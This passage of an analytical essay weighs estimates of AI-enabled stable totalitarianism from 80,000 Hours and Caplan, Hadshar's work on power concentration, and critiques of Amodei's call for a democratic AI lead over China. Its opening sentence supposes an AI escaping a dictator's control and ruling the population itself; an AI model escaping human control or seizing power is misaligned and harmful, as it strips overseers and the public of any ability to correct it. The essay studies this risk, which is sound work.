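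If the AI did escape his control, his regime would end, but the people under it could find themselves ruled by the AI instead.

### Estimates of how likely permanent rule is

80,000 Hours estimates the risk, over roughly the next century, of stable totalitarianism, meaning a regime that lasts for many millennia or forever. It gives a 25% chance that technology will make such entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3%. All three numbers are rough guesses, and raising the last to 50% would bring the total to about 3%.

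In 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, as he recalled on Econlib that year. The estimate, which 80,000 Hours also quotes, varied greatly with his assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |
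| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan's figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government if the only possibilities were one country or as many as today. His estimate therefore depends largely on his judgment about world government and little on AI. He made it long before today's models existed, and 80,000 Hours has described him as skeptical that AI will bring extreme, rapid change.

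Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% a century, which is fairly close to the 0.3%. But the two estimates measure different things, since Caplan counts only a world government, while 80,000 Hours also discusses a regime that entrenches itself in one large country. Neither uses data on how often regimes succeed in entrenching themselves with AI, because none has tried.

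80,000 Hours treats extreme power concentration as a more pressing problem than stable totalitarianism, which would require several unlikely steps. Extreme power concentration should be more likely, because a few people could gain enormous power without running a totalitarian regime or ruling forever. But Hadshar's profile doesn't show how much more likely it is, and she gives no overall probability for it.

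A regime that felt completely secure might also be less brutal. Hadshar notes that dictators restrict speech and torture dissidents partly to protect their power, so rulers who could never lose it would have less reason to do so. But they might still be cruel out of spite or fanaticism, and they would have no reason to fear the consequences.

### Building the same tools to stop a rival

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to refuse to sell China advanced chips, gain a large lead in powerful AI and use that lead to contain autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange that he uses Chinese repression to justify helping the US government build weapons, when he admits that Chinese citizens are most likely to suffer from that repression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that other critics accuse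 Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, or point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

Amodei's argument is less strange than the first criticism suggests, because he also fears that China could use its AI to conquer other countries. Ukraine's use of drones shows that a democracy may need such weapons to survive. Amodei could be right about the danger even if the charge about Anthropic's motives is true, but the charge is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell to the Pentagon.

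The criticism is more convincing about surveillance and propaganda. Surveilling Americans does not defend them against Chinese drones, and Amodei himself rules out using AI for surveillance or propaganda at home. But officials can still point to China to justify both, as the council in Hadshar's story does when it warns that China will overtake the United States. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American AI.

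His plan also has a drawback that follows from Caplan's argument. If the democratic alliance gained a decisive lead, no outside power could punish it for turning repressive. Its members would then have to restrain one another, which would be difficult if most of them depended on American models.
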